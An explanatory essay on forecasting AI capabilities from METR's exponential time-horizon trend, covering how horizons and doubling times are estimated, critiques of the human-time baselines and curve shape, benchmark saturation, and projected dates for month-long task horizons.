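# Forecasting AI capabilities from exponential trends, and the argument that the last part of a task is the hardest

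## What a trend forecast claims

Trend forecasters take a quantity that has grown at a steady pace, assume that the pace will hold, and calculate when the quantity will reach a level that matters. Engineers have done this for computer chips since the 1960s, and researchers now do it for artificial intelligence (AI). For AI, the quantity is some measure of what the best systems can do, and the level is a point at which people expect large effects, such as AI taking over much of the work of software engineers.

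A common objection is that the last part of a job is the hardest. A system that handles nine cases in ten may look nearly finished and still need more work than everyone has put into it so far. This objection does not obviously contradict the forecasts, because a capability can grow exactly as predicted without producing the result people were waiting for.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

Forecasting a capability requires a way to measure it. AI researchers usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare systems. Most benchmarks give the percentage of tasks a system solves, which is awkward for long-range forecasting because a score of 60% cannot double. Once the best systems get close to 100%, the benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers move to a harder one on which 60% means something else. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) noted in *Measuring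 AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that systems were approaching the maximum score on benchmarks more and more quickly. The field had no good common measure for systems as far apart as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the models of 2025.

Researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, proposed a measure called the time horizon. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. One METR task is to write a script that converts data files from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. It takes a person 56 minutes, so an AI with a horizon of about an hour should succeed at tasks of that length about half the time.

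The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult tasks are. People often take them to mean how long an AI can work unattended, but METR rejects that reading on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its web page for new measurements. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do any job for a day.

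The measure is useful for forecasting because it has no built-in ceiling and can run from seconds to months. Kwa and colleagues estimated that GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

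### Doubling times and straight lines

Those numbers grew by multiplication. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, as savings do at a fixed rate of compound interest. The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to double, and as long as growth is exponential it stays constant. If h0 is the value at the start, t is the time since then and D is the doubling time in the same units, the value at time t is

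h(t) = h0 · 2^(t/D)

With a horizon of 1 hour today and a doubling time of 7 months, the formula gives 2 hours after 7 months, 4 hours after 14 and 8 hours after 21. Growth over a year is a factor of 2^(12/D), with D in months. Small differences in D turn into very large differences in the result after a few years:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2× | 32× |
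| 7 months | 3.3× | 380× |
| 3.6 months | 10× | about 100,000× |

The lower two rows are real estimates for AI. Kwa and colleagues found a long-run doubling time of roughly seven months for 2019 to 2025, and in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported a recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

A forecaster usually wants the date at which the quantity reaches some level H, and so solves the formula for t to get t = D · log2(H/h0), where log2(H/h0) is the number of doublings between h0 and H. Going from 27 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, is a factor of about 6.2, or 2.6 doublings. That takes nine or ten months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and about a year and a half if each takes 7 months.

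Forecasters nearly always draw such data on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor. On an ordinary scale that shows time horizons at one millimetre per minute, the point for o3 would be 11 centimetres up, the 27-hour models would be at 1.6 metres, and GPT-2 would be a thirtieth of a millimetre above the axis, too low to see. On a logarithmic scale with one centimetre per doubling, GPT-2 and o3 are about 12 centimetres apart and the 27-hour models are 4 centimetres above o3. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on this scale, because the logarithm of h(t) rises by the same amount in each equal period, and a forecaster can extend that line with a ruler. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

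A logarithmic scale also makes errors look small. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) gave the model Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which appears on such a chart as a short vertical bar. An error in the starting value has a limited effect on a forecast of when models will reach a distant level, since being wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by only one doubling time. But the difference between two hours and twenty matters a great deal to someone deciding which tasks to give that model now.

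### Four steps that can each fail

A forecast of this kind consists of four steps:

1. Measure a capability at several dates.
2. Fit a growth rate to the measurements.
3. Assume that the rate continues.
4. Name the level at which something important happens.

Kwa and colleagues measured the horizons of models released between 2019 and 2025, fitted a doubling time of 207 days, and extended the line to estimate when horizons would reach one month of human work. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They added that real forecasts would have larger errors, because the interval covered noise in the data and some choices of method but left out most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would change and whether the tasks were a good guide to real work.

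Measurements can mislead because the tested tasks stand in for something wider. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, relays an example from Tamay Besiroglu: a similar analysis of chess in the early 1990s would have given the chess programs of the day horizons of hours or days. Converting chess ratings to human time is speculative, but the warning holds without it, since playing chess well told people very little about when computers would write software. A trend that is straight in human time also need not be straight in difficulty. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

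The 95% interval for the 207-day doubling time ran from 166 to 240 days, but the forecast also depends on which years go into the fit. Models from 2024 and early 2025 seemed to be improving faster than the long-run trend. When Kwa and colleagues extended only the recent trend, the forecast date for one-month tasks became earlier, around 2027. They had little confidence in this version, which was based on seven models.

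Past data cannot guarantee that a trend will continue. The line summarises what researchers, money and computers achieved over a certain period, and any of these can change. Kwa and colleagues expected that training models to act as agents and automating AI research would speed the trend up, and that limits on the growth of computing power could slow it down. Forecasters who know all this still misjudge the pace. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, a little above what the long-run trend implied. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the January forecasts now seemed "much too conservative" and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November, but it used a different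 and harder set of tasks, so the result does not settle which guess was closer.

The measurements provide almost no evidence for the last step, unlike the others. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers from early 2026, extends the trend and predicts that AI will handle tasks that take a person a week by 2028, a month by 2029 and a year by 2031. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, all three would come sooner. The chart doesn't show which of these task lengths is the point where the economy changes. Identifying that point requires an argument based on knowledge of how work gets done.

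Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing a month. The first was an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would also surpass humans at writing large applications, founding start-ups and making new scientific discoveries. The second was that new employees start to be worth their salary after about a month, once they have learned how the organization works, and an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the same things. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is a measurement, and Ngo's is about tasks in general rather than the software tasks in the forecast. The level also includes a 50% success rate, which is easy to overlook.

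### The argument from the last cases

The Pareto principle is the rule of thumb that about 80% of results come from 20% of causes. Applied to effort, it means that the first fifth of the work on a project gets most cases right and the remaining cases take the other four fifths. Critics of trend forecasts take this further. They argue that many uses may require close to complete reliability, and a system that works half the time, or even nine times in ten, is well short of that. The remaining cases tend to be rare and unlike one another, so fixing one does little to fix the next, and the last few per cent may take more work than everything before them. Epoch AI points out that real tasks often need success rates of 95% or more and gives driverless cars as the classic example. METR itself accepts that some tasks need at least 98% success before automating them is worthwhile, namely those where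 failures have serious consequences and are hard to spot. It adds that an AI which needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so that each failure takes more labour to fix.

The choice of success level would matter even if everything else in the forecast were right. If the tasks are representative, the doubling time is correct and the trend holds, then on the predicted day an AI reaches a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, which means it completes month-long software projects half the time. A company that gives it twenty such projects gets about ten that work, and somebody has to find out which ten. A forecast only of the 167-hour horizon has then come true, but a forecast that companies would have handed the work over by that day may have failed badly, and refining the trend line would not have prevented that.

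How much this matters depends on the job. Where people can check results easily, a 50% success rate is often good enough, since they can throw away the failures and run the system again. Kwa and colleagues would not rule out that an AI able to do one-month tasks could transform society even at 50% reliability. So the argument from the last cases does not show that the success rate used in a forecast is always too low, but it does mean that forecasters have to state and defend both a success rate and a task length.

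It also leaves open how long the extra reliability takes, and the two sides may disagree about this less than they seem to. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207. If that pattern holds, the 80% horizon reaches a given length a little over two doublings after the 50% horizon does, which is about 16 months at the long-run pace and about 8 at the pace of late 2026. METR expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend. Someone who takes the Pareto-style argument seriously will doubt this, and expect each further cut in the failure rate to take longer than the one before. The available tests cannot yet settle the question for the highest success rates. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in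 each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones among them.

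## Measuring capability in hours of human work

METR's researchers must calculate an AI's time horizon from how long people took on a set of tasks and which of those tasks the AI completed. Critics have questioned the choice of tasks, the people who were timed, and the calculation. Most of the problems they have found make the horizon of any single AI much less certain, but cast less doubt on how fast horizons are growing.

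### How METR calculates a horizon

The first step is to build tasks that a computer can score. Kwa and colleagues used 170 of them in 2025, nearly all from three collections:

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
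| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Research engineering in machine learning |

Each task has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

METR then timed human contractors on the tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average and generally got the same instructions as the AIs. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Nearly all the attempts at the very short SWAA tasks succeeded, but only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks did. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours, rather than the arithmetic mean of two and a half. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

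Next, the researchers ran each AI about eight times on every task and recorded each run as a pass or a fail. Finally they used logistic regression, a standard method for fitting an S-shaped curve to passes and failures. The curve gives the chance p that an AI succeeds at a task with human time t:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The computer finds the values of h and β that best match each AI's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β controls how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. An AI with a one-hour horizon and a β of 1 has odds of 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task, which is an 80% chance, and odds of 1 to 4 on a four-hour task.

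Many of the tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the calculation thousands of times on random resamples of the families, tasks and runs.

When an AI succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length, it mostly does so by succeeding consistently on some tasks and failing consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, found the same pattern across 26 AIs. All of an AI's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less information than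 single runs on eight different tasks, and the precision of a horizon depends mainly on the number of tasks.

METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 73 additions, 15 removals and 53 revisions, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, mainly because the tasks were different. The lower estimate for the older model and the higher one for the newer model made the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

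### Who the humans were

The human times are very noisy. METR (2026) estimated in March that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks rely on an expert's estimate instead of measured times. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* shows how wrong these estimates can be: METR's data put the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

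Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that the times are also biased. METR recruited its contractors mainly through its staff's professional networks and got about three successful attempts per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower workers earned more unless they had a real chance at the bonus for the fastest time. The contractors also knew little about the projects they worked on. When METR compared them with its own engineers on problems in METR's software, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. A "five-hour" task might take someone with the right background an hour. Witkin added that the tasks are artificial and that about a third of the HCAST collection has public solutions, which AIs may have seen in training.

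METR did not comment before the article came out, but it has addressed several of these points elsewhere. It accepts that its times are probably too long for experts, and recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. In the comparison on METR's own software, the AIs did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the engineers' times predicted. This clarifies the unit but doesn't make it more useful to an employer whose staff know their code. METR asked the contractors to work as quickly as possible, though Witkin is right that most of them had a financial incentive to work slowly.

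METR also recalculated its 50% horizons without the 15% of its task suite that it counts as public. Most changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it had done very well on a few RE-Bench tasks that were left out. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

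METR's main defence is that the growth rate matters more than any single horizon. If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too. Correcting the times would lower the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Forecasters using the uncorrected horizons would overestimate current capability, and at seven months per doubling, their dates would be about 16 months too early.

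Witkin replies that the error may not be the same at every length. Anyone needs about three seconds for a three-second question, while an expert might finish a "ten-hour" job in two hours. That would produce a slope error, a mistake about how fast the trend rises. Suppose the human times are right at 4 seconds and gradually drift until they are five times too long at 11 hours. The corrected range would span 11 doublings instead of the 13.3 in METR's data, so a measured doubling time of seven months should be about eight and a half. Growth would be slightly slower than METR reports. METR likewise argues that errors of this kind matter little when task lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

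Errors in the estimated human times distort the recent growth rate more than the long-run rate, because recent growth covers a shorter range. Going from 1 hour to 16 hours is four doublings. If people with the right background need only four hours for the "16-hour" tasks, it is two doublings, and the true doubling time over that period is twice the measured one. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a similar concern that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the long tasks have no measured human times.

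METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results, allowing for failed attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks that no human completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, since someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that.

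Witkin predicted that confidence intervals for the human times would be enormous. Including this uncertainty widened the intervals for the AIs' horizons by only 14%, although no such calculation can correct for recruiting an unrepresentative group. Stronger contractors may also have worked on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that might change the doubling time. This would make long tasks look too short, so METR would underestimate growth, which is the opposite of Witkin's concern.

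Results from other tasks also suggest that the growth rate is more robust than the length of the time horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning, but grew at similar rates. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different benchmark and a language model's estimates of how long the tasks would take humans, and still found a doubling time of about five months.

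### Why equal multiples are not equal steps

Whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale. If a time horizon doubles every seven months, its square root also grows exponentially, doubling every fourteen months, but its logarithm grows linearly. All three scales rank the AIs in the same order, and the test results alone cannot show which one measures ability correctly.

Changing the definition of a time horizon can change the trend even when the data stay the same. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human contractors. Under that definition, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The new measure becomes infinite once an AI is more reliable than people at every length, so it is bound to rise very steeply as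 AIs approach that point.

METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used the data to estimate the curve that relates human time to difficulty. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which is why the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was so easy for AIs. On METR's chart, the step from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one looks about as big as the step from one hour to four, but an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success at every task length.

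The new curve also predicted results on held-out task families better than a straight line did, on all twelve of the statisticians' measures. Much of the improvement was for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, around the level of GPT-4, and the new curve makes little difference for the strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated an ability score for each AI. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and matched them more closely than the horizons from their own improved method did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of hours. They do not dispute the exponential growth in the chart, but they see no reason why the relation between human time and difficulty should stay straight for tasks longer than those METR has tested. If each doubling between 27 hours and 167 is twice as hard as earlier ones, and ability keeps improving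 at the pace of late 2026, progress from 27-hour tasks to month-long tasks of 167 hours takes about 19 months instead of nine or ten. Another flat stretch, in which difficulty rises little as tasks get longer, would make it much quicker.

Some critics go further and argue that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as warming from 20 to 30, but on an exam the step from 40% to 60% may be easier than the step from 60% to 80%, depending on the questions. Hours are equal units of human time, but treating them as equal units of ability leads to strange conclusions. GPT-5's horizon on the 228-task suite was 214 minutes, and about six months later Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours. If ability were proportional to the horizon, those six months would have brought more than twice as much progress as the whole earlier history of AI.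 Counting doublings instead of hours avoids this conclusion, but the flat stretch shows that doublings are not equal steps in ability either.

I think the critics are right about the units, but a forecast of a date can survive the objection.

Suppose a forecaster predicts the month in which time horizons will reach 167 hours. Measuring capability by the square root or logarithm of the horizon gives the same month, as long as both the trend and the target are converted. But the choice of scale can change whether claims about amounts are true, such as the claim that AI became twice as capable in a year or improved more in 2026 than in 2025.

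The objection also weakens the case for expecting the trend to continue. A trend that is straight on a logarithmic scale is curved on others, and a forecaster who drew a straight line on one of those would get a different date. The reason to use the logarithm of hours is that it has worked so far. METR found that exponential growth fitted the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve.

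### When the tasks become too easy

METR's suite can saturate like any other benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 nearly saturated it in February 2026. The model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and according to Cotra, the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Because the model failed so few long tasks, the data could rule out a short horizon but not a very long one.

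The estimated horizon then depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which was better than its real performance, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks above 30 hours that could correct it. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

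Having few tasks makes horizon estimates unreliable well before full saturation. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had horizons between one and four hours, only 14 tasks were that long. Their topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, even without meaning to.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as already nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

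Longer tasks are expensive to time. At $50 to $100 an hour, one attempt at a 167-hour task costs roughly $8,000 to $17,000 before bonuses. If half the attempts fail, as they did on the longer tasks in 2025, and failures take as long as successes, three successful timings of a single task cost $50,000 to $100,000. The time one person would need alone may also be a poor measure of a long project's difficulty because, as Cotra notes, most projects of many months are bundles of shorter tasks that a team would divide up. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested using the calendar time a large team would take.

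### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another way to deal with saturation is to combine many benchmarks, so that new ones can take over as old ones wear out. Epoch AI does this in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each AI a single number. The formula behind it resembles METR's:

score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the AI's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker AIs from stronger ones. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, while Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the AIs' scores. A benchmark counts as hard if AIs that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it. This lets Epoch AI compare two AIs that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as enough other AIs have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

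The index has no natural unit. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every α. Epoch AI has to choose the zero point and the size of a unit, so a doubling of the index has no meaning. Nguyen and Fithian write that pooling benchmarks without a link to something like human time lets the index cover many of them but makes it harder to interpret.

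Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before. This comparison assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at both times, which depends on every benchmark following the same S-shaped curve. The result could also change with which benchmarks researchers choose to build, much as METR's recent trend changed when METR replaced some of its tasks. To predict when AI will be able to complete month-long software projects, a forecaster would still have to convert index points into hours, which brings back the problems with human times.

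## Estimating a doubling time and projecting it forward

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to AI models' horizons, plotted against the models' announcement dates. Its published doubling times range from about 70 days to 207 days, depending on which models and tasks the researchers included.

### Fitting the line

The line has the equation

log2(h) = a + b · t

where h is the horizon and t is the release date in months. The number a sets the height of the line and b is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time is D = 1/b. The usual way to choose a and b is least squares, which makes the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to as little as possible. Kwa and colleagues used this method in 2025 to get their doubling time of 207 days, or 6.8 months.

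A quicker method is to compare the first model with the last. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in early 2019, and o3 had one of 110 minutes about 74 months later. The horizon grew by a factor of 3,300, which is 11.7 doublings, or one every 6.3 months. This is shorter than 6.8 months because o3 was unusually good for its date. Kwa and colleagues calculated that chance alone would put a model that far above the line less than 1% of the time. A fitted line uses every model, so one exceptional model affects the result less than it does when only the endpoints are compared.

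METR got the 95% interval of 166 to 240 days by refitting the line to random resamples of the tasks and runs, with the same models each time. The interval therefore shows how much the doubling time might have differed with other tasks of the same kind, but not whether the pace was changing.

### Choosing the time window

In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three starting dates, on both its original tasks and its enlarged suite:

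| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged suite of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Fits that start at a later date show faster growth. The two long-run figures agree partly because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the enlarged task suite, and used their old time horizons in both fits.

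In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Much of the apparent speedup from the 2025 figure of 207 days comes from comparing a recent period with a long one, since METR's January estimates for models since 2024 were already 109 and 89 days. We also can't tell from the November figure whether growth sped up or slowed down during 2026, because METR had changed the tasks again.

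News reports often give a doubling time without the period it covers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. METR's original headline figure was seven months, and four months is close to its later estimate for models since 2023.

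Short windows have a statistical problem. If each measured horizon has an independent random error with standard deviation s, in doublings, the standard error of the slope is

s / √(Σ(t − t̄)²)

where t̄ is the average release date and the sum runs over all the models. Models far from the average date make the sum larger and the slope more precise. Suppose horizons really double every 7 months, and s is half a doubling, so that about 95% of measurements are within a factor of two of the truth. METR says its error bars have historically been about that wide. Twelve models spread evenly over six years would then usually give a doubling time between 6.4 and 7.7 months. Four models spread over one year could give anything from 4 months to 30. METR's real slopes should be more precise than this, because models share much of their error, but short windows are still much noisier than long ones.

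Estimates for single years vary a lot. For 2024 models, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days, while ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days. Greenblatt also gave 135 days for 2025 up to August and 210 days for the historical rate.

A long window has the opposite weakness, because it averages over any change. If horizons doubled every 7 months for five years and every 3.6 months in the sixth, comparing the start with the end would give a doubling time of about six months. That figure would be wrong for both periods, and if the faster growth continued, a forecaster using it would expect the next doubling much too late.

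The starting date also determines which part of the difficulty scale the models cross. In METR's enlarged suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AIs. A fit starting with GPT-4 in 2023 includes the models that crossed this range, so part of the fast growth since then may have required little extra ability. Greenblatt's estimate for 2025 mostly avoids this problem because, on METR's original tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of 56 minutes in February of that year, and GPT-5 reached 138 minutes in August.

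### Record-setting models and changing tasks

METR normally fits its line only to models that had the longest horizon of any model when they came out. Of the 33 models it had measured on the original tasks by January 2026, 17 had set a record. This keeps small, cheap models from lowering the line, since they don't show how far the best systems have come.

The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Suppose developers release three equally good models in a year, and each measured horizon has an independent error of half a doubling. The highest of the three will on average be about 1.3 times the true value. With ten such models, it will be about 1.7 times. So if developers go from three releases a year to ten, the record horizon rises by about a quarter even if the models don't improve. The effect is smaller when the models share some of the error, for example because the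 choice of tasks raises all their measured horizons together.

The chart may also be missing some records. METR warns that it does not include all of the most capable models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. If one of these would have set a record, the chart shows that advance later than it happened.

Changing the tasks changes the estimated slope if the new tasks affect weak and strong models differently, as they did in January 2026. The new estimate for models since 2023, 131 days, is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR pointed out that the interval covers the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks. Most of the tasks were in both suites, so the change was larger than the interval makes it look.

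Kwa and colleagues found a bigger difference on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on it, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks over a similar period. The researchers attributed part of the gap to the estimates of how long each bug would take a human. The estimators assumed an engineer who already knew the code, and they underestimated the time for the easiest bugs the most. Weaker models mainly solve easy bugs, so their horizons came out too short, which made progress look faster than it was.

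The software that runs the tests also makes some difference. When METR ran its original tasks on two systems, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on the first and 6 on the second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164. METR concluded that switching systems explained only a small part of the changes in its January estimates.

### How errors move a forecast date

A level error is a mistake about where the trend stands now. The time needed to reach a target H from a horizon h0 is D · log2(H/h0). If the true horizon is smaller than h0 by a factor k, the time needed is

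D · log2(k · H/h0) = D · log2(H/h0) + D · log2(k)

The forecast date is therefore too early by D · log2(k), where D is the doubling time and k is the factor of error. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which makes the forecast about 23 months too early if the doubling time is 7 months, and 12 months too early if it is 3.6 months. The delay is the same whether the target is a one-week task or a one-year task.

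An error in the estimated time horizon shifts a forecast by less time when growth is faster. METR's estimates for o3 range from 78 to 121 minutes, depending on the tasks, the test software and the version of the analysis. At 207 days per doubling, that range shifts a forecast by a little over four months. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for a systematic error in the human times would shift it by about eight months at the older pace and four at the newer one.

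A slope error is a mistake about how fast the trend rises, and its effect grows with each doubling projected. If the target is n doublings away and the true doubling time is D′ instead of D, the forecast is wrong by n · (D′ − D). If someone uses a doubling time of 7 months when the true value is 7.7, their forecast will be about two months early for a target 2.6 doublings away and about four and a half months early for one 6.5 doublings away.

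METR trusts its slope more than any single horizon estimate because most of the error in those estimates is shared across models. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AIs. If the sample happens to contain tasks that are easy for AIs, every model's horizon comes out too long, which changes the intercept a but not the slope b.

The long range of the data also makes the estimated doubling time less sensitive to errors in individual measurements. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or 3 seconds. Measured from GPT-2 to o3, the doubling time would be 5.4 months in the first case and 6.7 in the second. A sixfold difference in the starting point changes the pace by about a fifth, and by less in a line fitted to all the models.

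The level still matters even when the slope is well measured. A 10% slope error, which is larger than any that ErnestScribbler's corrections produced, affects the forecast as much as a 2.3-fold level error only when the target is 12 doublings away. Starting from 27 hours, 12 doublings leads to a task that would take one person about 55 years. For any target people usually discuss, uncertainty about current horizons would matter more than a 10% slope error.

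Doubling times estimated from different periods differ by much more than 10%. METR's January 2026 note described the long-run slope (one doubling every six to seven months) and the date it implied for a horizon of one working month (2030) as among the most important numbers to estimate. Even if METR measured that slope well, it may not hold for the next few years.

### The date of a one-month horizon

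The best public models of November 2026, with horizons of up to 27 hours, are 2.6 doublings short of a 167-hour working month. In April 2025, o3 was 6.5 doublings short. The two starting points and two doubling times give four dates:

| Starting point | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 207 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| o3, 110 minutes, April 2025 | March 2027 | December 2028 |
| Best public models, 27 hours, November 2026 | September 2027 | May 2028 |

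The choice of doubling time moves the forecast date by 21 months when the projection starts from o3, but by about eight and a half months when it starts from the newer models, because fewer doublings remain. Each new measurement replaces some of the projected growth with growth that has already happened, which is the main reason to keep updating a forecast even when forecasters disagree about the doubling time.

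The projected dates also depend on the starting horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, starting from the newer models gives a date about five months later than starting from o3. At 207 days per doubling (about 6.8 months), it gives a date about seven months earlier. The two starting horizons imply that the pace between April 2025 and November 2026 was between these rates, at about 4.9 months per doubling, but this estimate is unreliable because the horizons were measured on different task suites. The change of suite in January 2026 alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

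A forecaster must also decide whether to start from the latest model or from the fitted line. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, about half a year later than the December 2028 in the table, although both use a doubling time of 207 days. Counting back from mid-2029 at that pace gives a horizon of about one hour in April 2025, when o3's was nearly two hours. Starting from the line assumes that o3's lead is temporary and that later models will return to the old trend, while starting from o3 assumes that the lead will last. If the lead is instead an early sign of faster growth, both dates are too late.

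A forecast can depend as much on the target horizon as on the doubling time. Choosing a working year instead of a working month as the target adds 3.6 doublings, which take 25 months if the doubling time is 7 months and 13 months if it is 3.6 months. A disagreement over whether AI needs a one-month or a one-year horizon to do some job can therefore shift a forecast more than a tenfold error in measuring the horizons of today's models would.

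### Testing whether progress has sped up

Kwa and colleagues noticed in 2025 that recent models seemed to be improving faster, based on o3's position above the trend line and a fit to seven models. METR reported further evidence in a January 2026 note, which found that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper. A doubling time of 207 days would have given a factor of 2.5.

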